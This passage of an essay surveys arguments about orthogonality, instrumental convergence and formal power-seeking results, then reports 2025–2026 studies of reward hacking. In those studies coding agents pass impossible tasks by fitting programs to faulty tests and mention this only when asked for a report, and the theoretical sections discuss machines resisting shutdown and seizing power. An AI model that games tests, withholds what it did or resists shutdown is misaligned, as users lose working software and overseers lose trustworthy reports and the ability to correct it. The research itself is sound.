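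Dung replies that internalism does not support the optimist's conclusion. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice, but feel no pull to follow it. Internalists do not deny that such people exist. They say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgements, because a genuine judgement would move him. They would have to say the same about a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. The machine would be insincere, but it would still kill everybody. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

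This defeats the argument from internalism as most philosophers now understand it. A bolder optimist could say that moral truth shapes the goals of any mind that grasps it, whatever that mind wanted before. The professor is some evidence against this, though the optimist can always answer that the professor has not truly grasped moral truth. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but admits that he cannot refute it without circularity, because his case against it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which the optimist denies.

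Even if moral truth did govern intelligent machines, people might not like the result. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on it would convert all available matter, including human beings, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. A morality more appealing to most people might consist largely of rules against harming others, with very little guidance on how to spend free time. A machine could respect everyone's rights and still go on counting sand. The Tall Order would therefore protect better against harm than against banality.

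### The general and the foot soldier

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people who warn of catastrophe from AI have used the word "intelligence" in two senses. The warning is roughly that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and that superintelligent AI therefore threatens human existence. Müller and Cannon accept that a machine with general intelligence, like ours but greater, could escape our control, and that merely instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. But these premises are about different kinds of intelligence, so the conclusion does not follow from them.

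Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order and doesn't ask what the order is for. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A present-day Go program resembles the soldier, since it deals only with the board and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and realize that it could bribe its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realize all this would never come to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it could have the other thoughts but not this one.

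Häggström and Dung both answer that the machine can entertain any thought a human can. It could write the best book ever published on the ethics of games and still have winning at Go as its only goal. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, but not from the ability to reason about morality.

Müller and Cannon also point out that humans reflect on their goals and change them, so it would be strange if a superior intelligence never did. Häggström replies that an agent needs some standard to judge whether another goal would be better than its own. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will judge a switch to caring about ecosystems by whether it leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its original goal. Arbital gives a human parallel in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he does not want people to die,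 and he can foresee what he would do after taking it.

There are exceptions, such as a paperclip maximiser captured by a stronger machine devoted to ecosystems. The stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the ecosystem goal, but promises to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees in order to protect the paperclips. Bostrom lists less dramatic cases, including an agent that adopts keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trust it.

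This reply explains why a machine with one clear goal would keep it, but not why humans are so different. Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they have little insight into what those goals are, and that the paperclip maximiser's rigidity shows steadfastness rather than stupidity. Dung suggests that people's true final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which they never revise. That is hard to reconcile with hunger strikers, or with Millgram's lawyer, who gave up prestige for teaching without considering such drives.

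Häggström's suggestion is better, but it makes the stability of a machine's goals depend on what those goals are like. If humans revise their goals because they are vague, numerous and in conflict, then a machine whose goals are like that may revise them too. Müller and Cannon have not shown that general intelligence leads to better goals, nor have their critics shown that a generally intelligent machine would have the sort of goal that resists revision.

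### Beliefs and values that do not come apart

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor doubts that minds divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which don't change. She rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view, that all goals converge as intelligence grows. She expects greater intelligence to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones.

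Taylor argues that an agent's behaviour does not show how much of it is due to beliefs and how much to values. For example, one householder might think the chance of a fire is 1 percent and count the loss as 200, while another thinks the chance is 2 percent and counts the loss as 100. The expected loss is 2 for both, so they will pay the same for fire insurance. Taylor concludes that if beliefs change with intelligence, values probably do too. This is one of her weaker arguments, as she acknowledges. If both householders saw the fire statistics, they would probably start to behave differently, because the evidence would correct their estimates of the risk without changing how they feel about the loss.

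Her argument from changing concepts is more persuasive. People state their goals in terms of what they think exists, and learning can change that. Someone who lives to please Zeus will no longer know what to aim for once he concludes that Zeus doesn't exist. Taylor thinks the idea of a paperclip also becomes less natural to a mind that understands physics far better than we do. That may be so, but people kept using tables after learning that they are mostly empty space. Goals about ordinary objects seem to survive new physics fairly well, and trivial goals are often about ordinary objects.

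Taylor also observes that people who think hard about ethics tend to notice and correct inconsistencies in their values. This is surely true of many people, and the correction looks more like a change of values than a discovery of facts. But two people who each make their values consistent can still end up with incompatible values.

Häggström describes the same range of possibilities by asking where goals settle when an agent keeps revising them. On the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal could be a stable endpoint. On the Tall Order, there is only one. There might also be a modest number, in which case designers would need to start a machine near a good one. Taylor guesses that the truth is only three degrees from full convergence, but isn't sure what question she is answering with this number. In a comment on her essay, the writer Wei Dai replied that it makes little practical difference,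 because the choice of starting values is as important as ever as long as superintelligent machines can end up with different values and only some of those are acceptable to us.

### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay that draws on the British philosopher Nick Land, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist but argues that we should not expect one. It makes the Darwinian argument that, among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence, open options and a better understanding of the world for their own sake will tend to beat those with petty goals. A paperclip maximiser has to learn enough physics and strategy to outdo its rivals while preserving its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of the world changes. It must also resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable.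 All this takes effort that its rivals can use to get ahead.

Making even a few paperclips during a race for resources can seriously handicap an agent. Suppose two rivals can each double their resources every year, but one uses 1 percent of its resources for paperclips before each doubling. After a century it will have only about 37 percent as much as the other, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. An agent that plans well would therefore make no paperclips until the race was over, and then make as many as it liked. Arbital gives a similar reply to an argument about curiosity, which is that an intelligent paperclip maximiser will do science if that leads to more paperclips in the long run. The agent would still have to remember what a paperclip is, but that disadvantage looks small.

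The essay replies that selection tests whether a motive holds up through repeated upheavals, not whether an agent can be patient once. Its example is human history. Evolution gave our ancestors urges to explore the next valley and to win status, and these urges, combined with general intelligence, led to rockets and abstract mathematics. The example illustrates well how far goals can drift from their origins. But people also use rockets and mathematics to win status, and casinos thrive, as the essay acknowledges.

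A trivial goal could also escape competition if the machine that held it gained a decisive lead early and suppressed all rivals. The essay treats this as the crux. It argues that such a machine would still have to watch for threats, repair itself and police its successors, so it could never stop thinking. That may be true, but its thinking would still serve a trivial goal, such as making paperclips. The essay names evidence that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable systems keeping their literal training targets when their picture of the world changes.

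If the argument succeeds, it offers little comfort to anyone worried about banality, because the winners would use their intelligence to get ever more intelligence. That would be a purer case of a means becoming an end than Simmel's example of money, and Arendt would have asked what all the intelligence was for. The essay's answer is that such a future might contain richer understanding and beauty, even if no humans were there to enjoy them. That is possible, but selection would favour them only insofar as they helped an agent win.

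### Can one goal guide a flexible mind?

The Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen argued in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) that no flexible intelligence could operate with a single rigid goal. His reason is the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out what is relevant from an unlimited number of facts and possible consequences. A paperclip maximiser that set out to remove every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, power cuts, software bugs and sunspots, among much else. It would then have to consider how its remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop termites would lead to more rust. No physically possible computer could work through all the combinations.

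Living things avoid the problem by having many values that act as filters. An animal spits out a bitter berry without first calculating how it might affect its survival. These filters often conflict, which Heylighen considers useful because each one keeps the others from going to extremes. He thinks language models have absorbed something similar from human writing. A model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory will not propose human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

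An intelligent agent needs a quick sense of what is relevant, as Heylighen says, but that does not mean this sense must come with humane values. A chess program cannot examine every possible game, so it uses learned or programmed shortcuts to find promising moves, yet it still plays only to win. A swindler has excellent common sense about people and uses it to cheat them. If the number of possible obstacles made single-minded goals unworkable, it would do the same to most other ambitious goals, since anyone who builds a hospital also faces rust and termites.

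Heylighen's point about language models is more specific and more interesting, because it concerns what one kind of training tends to produce. Human writing does contain far more condemnation of murder than praise for it. But it also contains convincing villains, and a good predictor of text has to be able to write their lines. Developers then train the models further by rewarding certain results, and Heylighen warns that the harder they push a system to maximise one measure, the more it will look for loopholes. We have to measure whether the values in the text survive that pressure, because we can't deduce it from the frame problem.

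### Practices in place of goals

All of these arguments assume that a rational agent has goals, whether one or many. Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) rejects that assumption, arguing that rational people do not aim at final goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. People instead take part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship or theatre. Grietzer adapts the term from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre to mean a self-sustaining, self-developing network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions.

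His main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists many merits, such as elegant proofs, strong theorems and clear exposition. But he thinks the best work is also part of a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to more good mathematics of many kinds. Mathematicians can sense that a piece of work is "on to something" before they can say what.

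Grietzer thinks it is backwards to treat the sense of being on to something as just a useful guide to elegant proofs and strong theorems, as if those were what mathematicians really want. When the larger quality reliably produces these smaller merits, and they in turn feed it, he takes this as evidence that mathematicians were right to care about the larger quality for its own sake. Doing excellent mathematics today is also normally about the best thing one can do *within mathematics* to bring about excellent mathematics tomorrow. He admits unusual exceptions, such as a billionaire offering $100 billion for mathematical research if a great mathematician will do some long division by hand.

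Grietzer sums up this structure as "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about honesty tries to make the world more honest, but does it honestly. Scientists who used fraud and bribery to spread what they believed to be true would destroy the process that corrects their mistakes. A government that set up a secret police to protect democracy, and raised the police budget each time they reported a new enemy, would soon have a powerful force with an interest in finding enemies.

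He also gives a rule that a machine could follow. To choose an action *a*, the agent adds two scores:

value of *a* = *f*(how honest *a* is) + *g*(how much honesty to expect later, given *a*)

Both scores have an upper limit, and the limit on *g* is lower, say 3 against 10 for *f*. A great lie that would make the agent perfectly honest ever after scores only 0 + 3 = 3, though an ordinary maximiser of total honesty would tell it. Plain speaking that does little for future honesty scores 8 + 1 = 9. A slightly less frank answer that does a lot for future honesty scores 7 + 3 = 10, so the agent chooses that. It will make small sacrifices of present honesty for the future but not enormous ones, however large the promised gain.

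This rule would block many of the disasters in the previous section's theorems, which depend on an agent that will give up any amount of one good for a little more of another. But it is hard to say where a practice stops. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes a bus to her office or buys amphetamines. He asks the same about an AI mathematician that opens a programming tool, searches for new papers or consumes the Earth for computing power. He thinks mathematics has natural boundaries that would exclude consuming the Earth, but he does not claim to have drawn them.

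His remedy is to pair each practice with a "support practice" that handles resources and maintenance, much as a couples' therapist supports a marriage without being part of it. He recognises that this moves the difficulty to the support practice. An AI therapist might serve a couple on Mars with perfect tact and strip the Earth to do it better. So he relies on virtues such as kindness and honesty, which he treats as practices that apply to everything an agent does. The machine's safety then depends mostly on these virtues and little on its love of mathematics. A reader of the newsletter version also asked why excellence in a machine's own activities should resemble human virtue.

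Practices might also fail to prevent banality, because a practice can sustain itself without being worth much. Good gossip leads to more good gossip, and a law school's success in the rankings helps it stay near the top. Grietzer can answer that a real practice must also produce many smaller things that people already have reason to value, as mathematics produces elegant proofs. But this excludes the rankings only because somebody has judged that elegant proofs are worth having and high rankings are not. His account describes how people pursue what they love more accurately than the paperclip story does, but it still needs a standard for telling which loves are worthwhile.

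### What the worry about banality needs

An obedient AI system, like Liu's sales bot, can produce banal outcomes without having trivial goals of its own, because it pursues the goals set by the company that runs it. In this case, the worry rests only on the modest claim that skill does not guarantee good ends, as the clever poisoner shows. Armstrong's examples of brilliant scientists include the humane Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime programme of biological experiments on prisoners.

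If the trivial goal is the machine's own, the worry also depends on such a machine being possible, and Armstrong makes a strong case that it is. The machine need not be as easy to build as a wiser one, because companies reward what they can count and might build it even if a wise machine were simpler in principle. The goal need not be permanent either, since the machine could use up the planet before recognizing that the goal was trivial.

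The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about likelihood. Dung offers some direct evidence for it from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. Developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward they specify, including a meaningless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle forever, collecting points instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Dung infers that skill and goal are independent in these systems.

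The inference has two gaps. First, rewarding a system for points does not prove that it wants points, just as evolution "rewarded" people for having children without making children the only thing they want. Second, the systems that went in circles could do little else. Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn to handle the full range of real-world problems from a reward as simple as a game score. If broad ability requires richer training, that training may also produce richer goals, though not necessarily good ones.

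## What a trivial goal could do in capable hands

In 2003, Bostrom introduced the example of a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, to argue that even a trivial goal could lead to catastrophe. The machine could make more paperclips if it had more wire, factories and electricity, and if there were fewer people who might switch it off. None of these is part of the goal, but a capable planner would recognize that each helps. Because the goal sets no limit on the number of paperclips, the machine would have no reason to stop.

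Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and survival. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares these agents to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to refuel. If the claim is right, a trivial goal is no protection, because a machine could need as much power to pursue it as to pursue a grand one.

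### Five useful means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an early version of the argument, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources unless its designers were careful. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but we would not normally say they have a drive to file them.

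Bostrom lists five instrumental goals and attaches conditions to each. Survival, for example, is useful to an agent if its goal lies at least partly in the future and it could help achieve that goal by still existing then. Such an agent need not fear death or value its own life.

An agent has reason to keep its present goals because, as Häggström pointed out, it will judge any new goal by the one it already has. Bostrom thought that a software agent could have more reason to preserve its goal than to survive, since a copy with the same goal would carry on the work just as well. But an agent might drop part of its goal if storing that part used more resources than it was ever likely to be worth. People also knowingly change their own goals, as when they decide to have a child whom they expect to love but do not yet care about.

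*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in Philosophical Studies, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so cannot be failing to take the means to it. This may be correct about what rationality requires, but it doesn't help much in predicting behaviour. The paperclip machine will still choose to keep its goal, even if giving it up would not be irrational.

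Better thinking helps an agent only if the improvement is worth the resources it takes. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice may also need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom thought an agent would have a very strong reason to improve itself in the special case where its goal has no natural limit and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

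Better technology also has drawbacks, including the effort of learning to use it. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have been quite rational, since the looms were going to make their skills worthless. Bostrom therefore made his stronger claim only about what he called a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. A singleton would have reason to perfect any technology that helped it shape the world, though it might avoid inventions that could threaten its own stability.

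Resources are more useful to an agent with the technology to exploit them. A sufficiently advanced machine could turn almost any matter into whatever served its goals, and could launch a spacecraft that copied itself from star to star. This expansion would require so few resources that even small gains would justify it. Bostrom argued that a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos to build defences and calculate better plans. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack such technology or have equally powerful rivals.

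Counting the sand on Boracay is a finite task, unlike making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom discussed such goals in a footnote about a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the machine could count them repeatedly to make sure there are 32, and acquire more resources to keep counting. Each count would add less certainty than the last, but even a tiny gain is better than none if the machine has nothing else to do.

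The machine would keep checking its count only if the checks used nothing it valued. If another count would raise its confidence by one part in a million, but its designers had made it value the resources for that count at two parts in a million, it would stop. Modest goals are therefore less worrying than unlimited ones, provided that designers make the machine weigh the resources it uses.

### From useful to pursued

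In defining convergence, Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him with many of his ends, but he is not trying to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. He also imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to develop advanced technology, the milk would arrive later.

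Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would be useful to many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last supports a prediction of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state seeking power need not obliterate its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people.

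These are good objections to the claim that any capable agent would be dangerous, but they don't apply to the paperclip machine. Thorstad stays out of the bank because of his other values, and the paperclip machine has no other values. Bostrom made the same point about a machine that calculates the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for years because cooperation produced the most digits, then turn on them as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying them. Such a goal is dangerous because it is the machine's only goal. A machine that also cared somewhat about people might behave tolerably even if its favourite activity was counting sand.

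### Why options are usually worth keeping

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turned the planet and everyone on it into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. Critics replied that such stories project human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the question mathematically. They studied simplified worlds with a fixed set of states, each with a reward, and asked what an agent would do if it always chose the course with the most reward.

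Suppose a machine can either let someone shut it down for good or stay on and then settle in the kitchen or the library. The three endings have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in some order.

| Shut down | Kitchen | Library | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

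Staying on is best in four of the six cases. If there were 99 rooms with different rewards, staying on would be best in 99 cases out of 100. The machine doesn't need to value survival for this to happen, because shutdown is only one ending and it rules out all the others.

The general proof uses the same idea. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the kitchen's makes staying on the better choice. Each arrangement that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with a different one that favours staying on, so shutdown is the best choice in at most half of them. Turner and colleagues proved that, in worlds with the right symmetries, at least half of the ways of rearranging any given set of rewards favour the choice that leaves more options open. They defined power as the average reward an agent could obtain from a state by acting optimally. When rewards are random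 numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown gives an average of 1/2, while a choice between two rooms gives 2/3, because the machine can take the better one.

More power is not always the better choice, even in this model. Suppose a long road leads to three towns and a short cut leads to only two of them. The long road keeps more options open, but a driver who is equally likely to prefer any of the towns should take the short cut two times out of three. Turner and colleagues gave an example with these proportions to show that their theorem is not true by definition.

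Turner et al. (2021) cautioned in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. The results assume an agent that sees the whole state of its world and acts perfectly, which trained systems rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of perfect choice. They needed only that changing a system's goal would redirect it towards different outcomes, which is true of many ways of making decisions. Turner has since called the focus on optimal behaviour misleading, partly because a system trained with a reward need not end up pursuing that reward.

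The theorem also gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards. Thorstad objects that we can learn little from this about any real agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If his options included many other crimes against her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. But it isn't luck that his actual values don't, because his upbringing made some values far more likely than others. Training may do the same for a machine.

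He also shows that the result is easy to reverse by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine can enter but never leave, and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most rearrangements of the rewards will favour going there. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, people could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible machine would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, counting states is not a good way to predict what it would do.

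This is a serious problem for predicting the behaviour of a machine with unknown goals. But we can tell without counting states that the paperclip machine would avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, since it could make no paperclips in either. The original argument is therefore stronger when we know the machine's goal than when we know nothing about it.

### Random desires

Gallow instead imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He treats how much she wants each possible world as an independent random draw, and expects no world to please her more than any other. On these assumptions, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources.

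He does find three weaker biases. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with a certain result could be wonderful or terrible by her standards, while a gamble's value is an average over several results, so it is less likely to be her best option.

She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can keep them and choose between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that will make her take a. She is comparing three worlds: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

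Finally, she tends to prefer choices that lead to more choices. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, she will wait unless today's is her favourite of the five. This preference differs from a desire to survive, and can lead her to risk death. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Because roulette leads to more choices, she is more likely to play it than to take the safe option.

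Gallow's result depends largely on his assumption that Sia's desires cover entire worlds, including what she did to bring them about. This makes her as likely to hate acquiring resources as to enjoy having them. He has a reason for the assumption, since a machine devoted to pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to conquer anyone. But an engineer who builds a machine to make paperclips will probably give it a goal about paperclips, not about how it gets them. For goals of that kind, resources are useful far more often than Gallow's model implies. His result mainly shows that we cannot predict catastrophe just from not knowing what an AI wants, and he concludes that researchers should find out what AI systems want.

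### When power is worth pursuing

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim. He too assumes that we don't know the agent's goals, but he takes its preferences to concern only final outcomes. He also assumes that the agent prefers some outcomes to others, that any such set of preferences is possible, and that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Unlike Gallow, he does not require the values of different outcomes to be independent.

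He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option allows everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival usually fits this description, because a living agent can remain inactive, as a dead one does, but also has other options.

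Most real choices involve giving up one ability to get another, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of power can settle all of them, because which option gives more power depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster will choose A, which makes the disaster impossible, while B leaves a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose B, which offers a 1/2 chance of it, compared with 1/3 under A.

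The difficulty disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. For nearly any goal, that is better than nearly any other position. But trying to get it may still not be worthwhile. If total success is worth 1 to a machine, failure is worth 0, and it can expect 0.9 without trying to seize power, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. A machine that wants 32 paperclips and already has them would need to be almost certain of success, while one that wants to fill the galaxy with paperclips might try even if its chance were very small.

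Tarsney thinks we can predict relatively little about AI agents from instrumental convergence if they live among many others of similar strength, as people do. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends all like the same pizza and each would defer to the others, each has absolute power over the order. The case for catastrophe is strongest for a single machine with an unlimited goal, no other values and no equals. Bostrom described roughly such a machine, but the formal results do not show that anyone is likely to build it.

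### Why the future might also be dull

A machine that killed everyone to make paperclips would do enormous harm and produce nothing that made up for it. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that much less foolish goals could also end badly. He thought a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain "almost nothing of worth", and that leaving out a single value could ruin the outcome.

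His best-known example is boredom. Suppose a machine has to plan a thousand evenings for us and can choose from a thousand pastimes. The best is worth 1 the first time and the others are worth at least 0.9, but each pastime loses half its value every time we repeat it. A different pastime each evening is worth at least 900 in total, while repeating the best one is worth less than 2, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never reaches 2. A machine with every human value except boredom would count each repetition as 1, so it would score the repeated evenings at 1,000 and choose them.

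A machine needs to explore only as long as further searching is worth the effort. This answers the objection that any intelligent machine would need something like boredom, because an agent that never tries anything new will miss better methods. A gold-mining machine would look for new seams when the old ones ran out, but this would not lead it to give people more variety in their lives.

How much is lost depends on how values combine. If people tire only slightly, so that each repetition is still worth 0.8, the repeated evenings are worth about 800 and the loss is at most a fifth. A strict hedonist, who thinks only pleasure matters, would see no loss if the machine could keep the thousandth evening as pleasant as the first. Someone who thinks variety, friendship and knowledge each add value independently would regret losing variety but still count the rest. The loss is close to total only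 if most of what we value becomes nearly worthless without variety.

Consciousness is a much better example than boredom. Yudkowsky also imagined a machine that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Hedonists would find nothing of value in that future, and most people who value friendship or knowledge think they matter because of what it is like to experience them. So at least one value seems fragile in his sense.

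How we judge a future also depends on whether we compare it with nothing or with the best possible one. If a galaxy could have held a million trillion happy people but holds only a trillion, it has lost 99.9999 percent of its potential, assuming value adds up across people. But it would still hold over a hundred times as many people as are alive today, all of them happy, so it would be odd to describe it as containing "almost nothing of worth."

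In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how a future could end up with no conscious inhabitants even if no machine had a trivial goal. He imagined an economy of digital workers whom their owners could copy and edit cheaply. Workers who spent time on music or friendship would lose out to those who did not, and competition might also eliminate consciousness if it used resources without making workers more productive. The result, which he compared to a Disneyland without children, could be a society with astonishing technology and wealth but nobody to benefit from them.

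This extends Weber's argument that a manufacturer must follow the market or go out of business to its extreme. It relies on two large assumptions. The first is that a mind can do all the useful work without being conscious, and nobody knows whether it can. The second is that competition would eliminate everything unprofitable, although laws and customs have often protected holidays and childhood from it. If consciousness does come with intelligence, the workers would experience this future, but they might not enjoy it.

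### Whose standards?

A paperclip maximiser would presumably prefer to turn the metal in an art gallery into paperclips. Calling the future it would create banal therefore seems to mean only that people would not like that future, and people have often been wrong to dismiss unfamiliar things.

Yudkowsky answers that any judgement of improvement needs a standard, and that ours has to come from us. Someone who hopes the future will be stranger and better than anything we can imagine is already relying on human values, including curiosity and a willingness to be surprised. He is right on this point. The paperclip machine's indifference to galleries is no more neutral than our fondness for them, and it gives us no reason to abandon our own view.

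But the answer doesn't justify calling every unfamiliar future worthless. Yudkowsky once named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and wrote that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just those few. If so, a future could differ from ours in nearly every detail and still be worth having, which makes value seem less fragile than his essay suggests.

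A future with no conscious beings is easier to judge than a strange one, because it goes well for no one by any standard, human or alien. The harder case is a conscious machine that gets intense pleasure from every paperclip. A hedonist would have to count that pleasure, and might prefer the machine's future to ours. People who think pleasure in something worthless adds little to a life can still call that future banal, but they need to defend that view of pleasure, much as Wiener needed a reason to think less of the engineer who enjoyed his player-piano.

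## Do present AI systems pursue goals narrowly?

We can work out in theory what a paperclip machine would do, but not whether anyone is likely to build one. Researchers have therefore started to study how existing AI systems fail, and whether they do so by pursuing a goal too single-mindedly.

AI systems can fail in ways other than pursuing a goal too narrowly. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to find a cheap flight to Rome. The assistant might book the lowest fare despite its two overnight stops, which would be pursuing a narrow goal too well. It might book the right flight on Monday and then, given the same request on Tuesday, book a flight to Romania, which would suggest that it has no stable goal. Or it might have learned to value protecting the climate, put little effort into the search and report that it found nothing cheap. In that case it has at least two values and has handled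 the conflict between them badly.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports all three pictures in different circumstances, though only the overnight stops resemble the paperclip story. AI systems do sometimes pursue goals narrowly, but the goal is usually a task somebody set rather than one of the system's own.

### Passing tests without doing the work

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or task measure without doing what people meant it to capture. It is Goodhart's law applied to AI. Cases are often hard to count because someone has to judge whether a system earned its high score. One solution is to set tasks that nobody can pass honestly, so that any pass counts as reward hacking.

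Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, did this with coding agents, which are language models that write and run software with little supervision. Each task came with a description and some tests, one of which required a wrong answer, as if a task to add two numbers had a test requiring 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails such a test, so any program that passes has cheated. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 of these tasks, each time by making its program fit the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90, and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60.

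Ghosh also set an equal number of tasks whose tests contradicted each other. No model passed any of these, because a single exception in the program can't satisfy both tests. Across both kinds of task, the cheating rates were 21.7 percent for Sonnet, 2.8 percent for Opus and 1.7 percent for Haiku. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many of the tasks can be passed by cheating. Cheating also did not rise steadily with ability, since Sonnet is weaker than Opus but cheated far more.

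A program that adds correctly except when somebody enters 2 and 2 is no use to the user, whether the mistake is in the description or the test. This weakens one possible defense of Sonnet, that tests also tell a programmer what the user wants.

A plain instruction not to write special exceptions for tests cut Sonnet's cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1, and Sonnet solved as many honest tasks as before. A paperclip machine, by contrast, would not stop making paperclips because somebody asked it to. Sonnet seems to have treated passing the tests as the job until someone told it otherwise. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed all 55 of their cheats in the main study, but Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned theirs until then.

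AI models have more room to cheat on loosely specified tasks. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 38 research tasks without suggesting that they cheat. It found reward hacking in 30.5 percent of attempts at open-ended tasks, but in only 2.9 percent of attempts at tasks that required a specific piece of software.

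Earlier studies found a similar pattern in models since replaced by newer ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking much more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. Reward hacking also became rarer in successive reasoning models from Anthropic, though the study could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

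The zero for Sonnet 4.5 and the 39 of 90 for Sonnet 5.5 come from different tests, so they don't show that Anthropic's models have become worse. But a model with a clean record on one test can belong to a family that cheats on another. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that the leading coding agents tend to obtain the answers to hard problems rather than derive them, which gives some support to the idea that cheating has moved to harder work.

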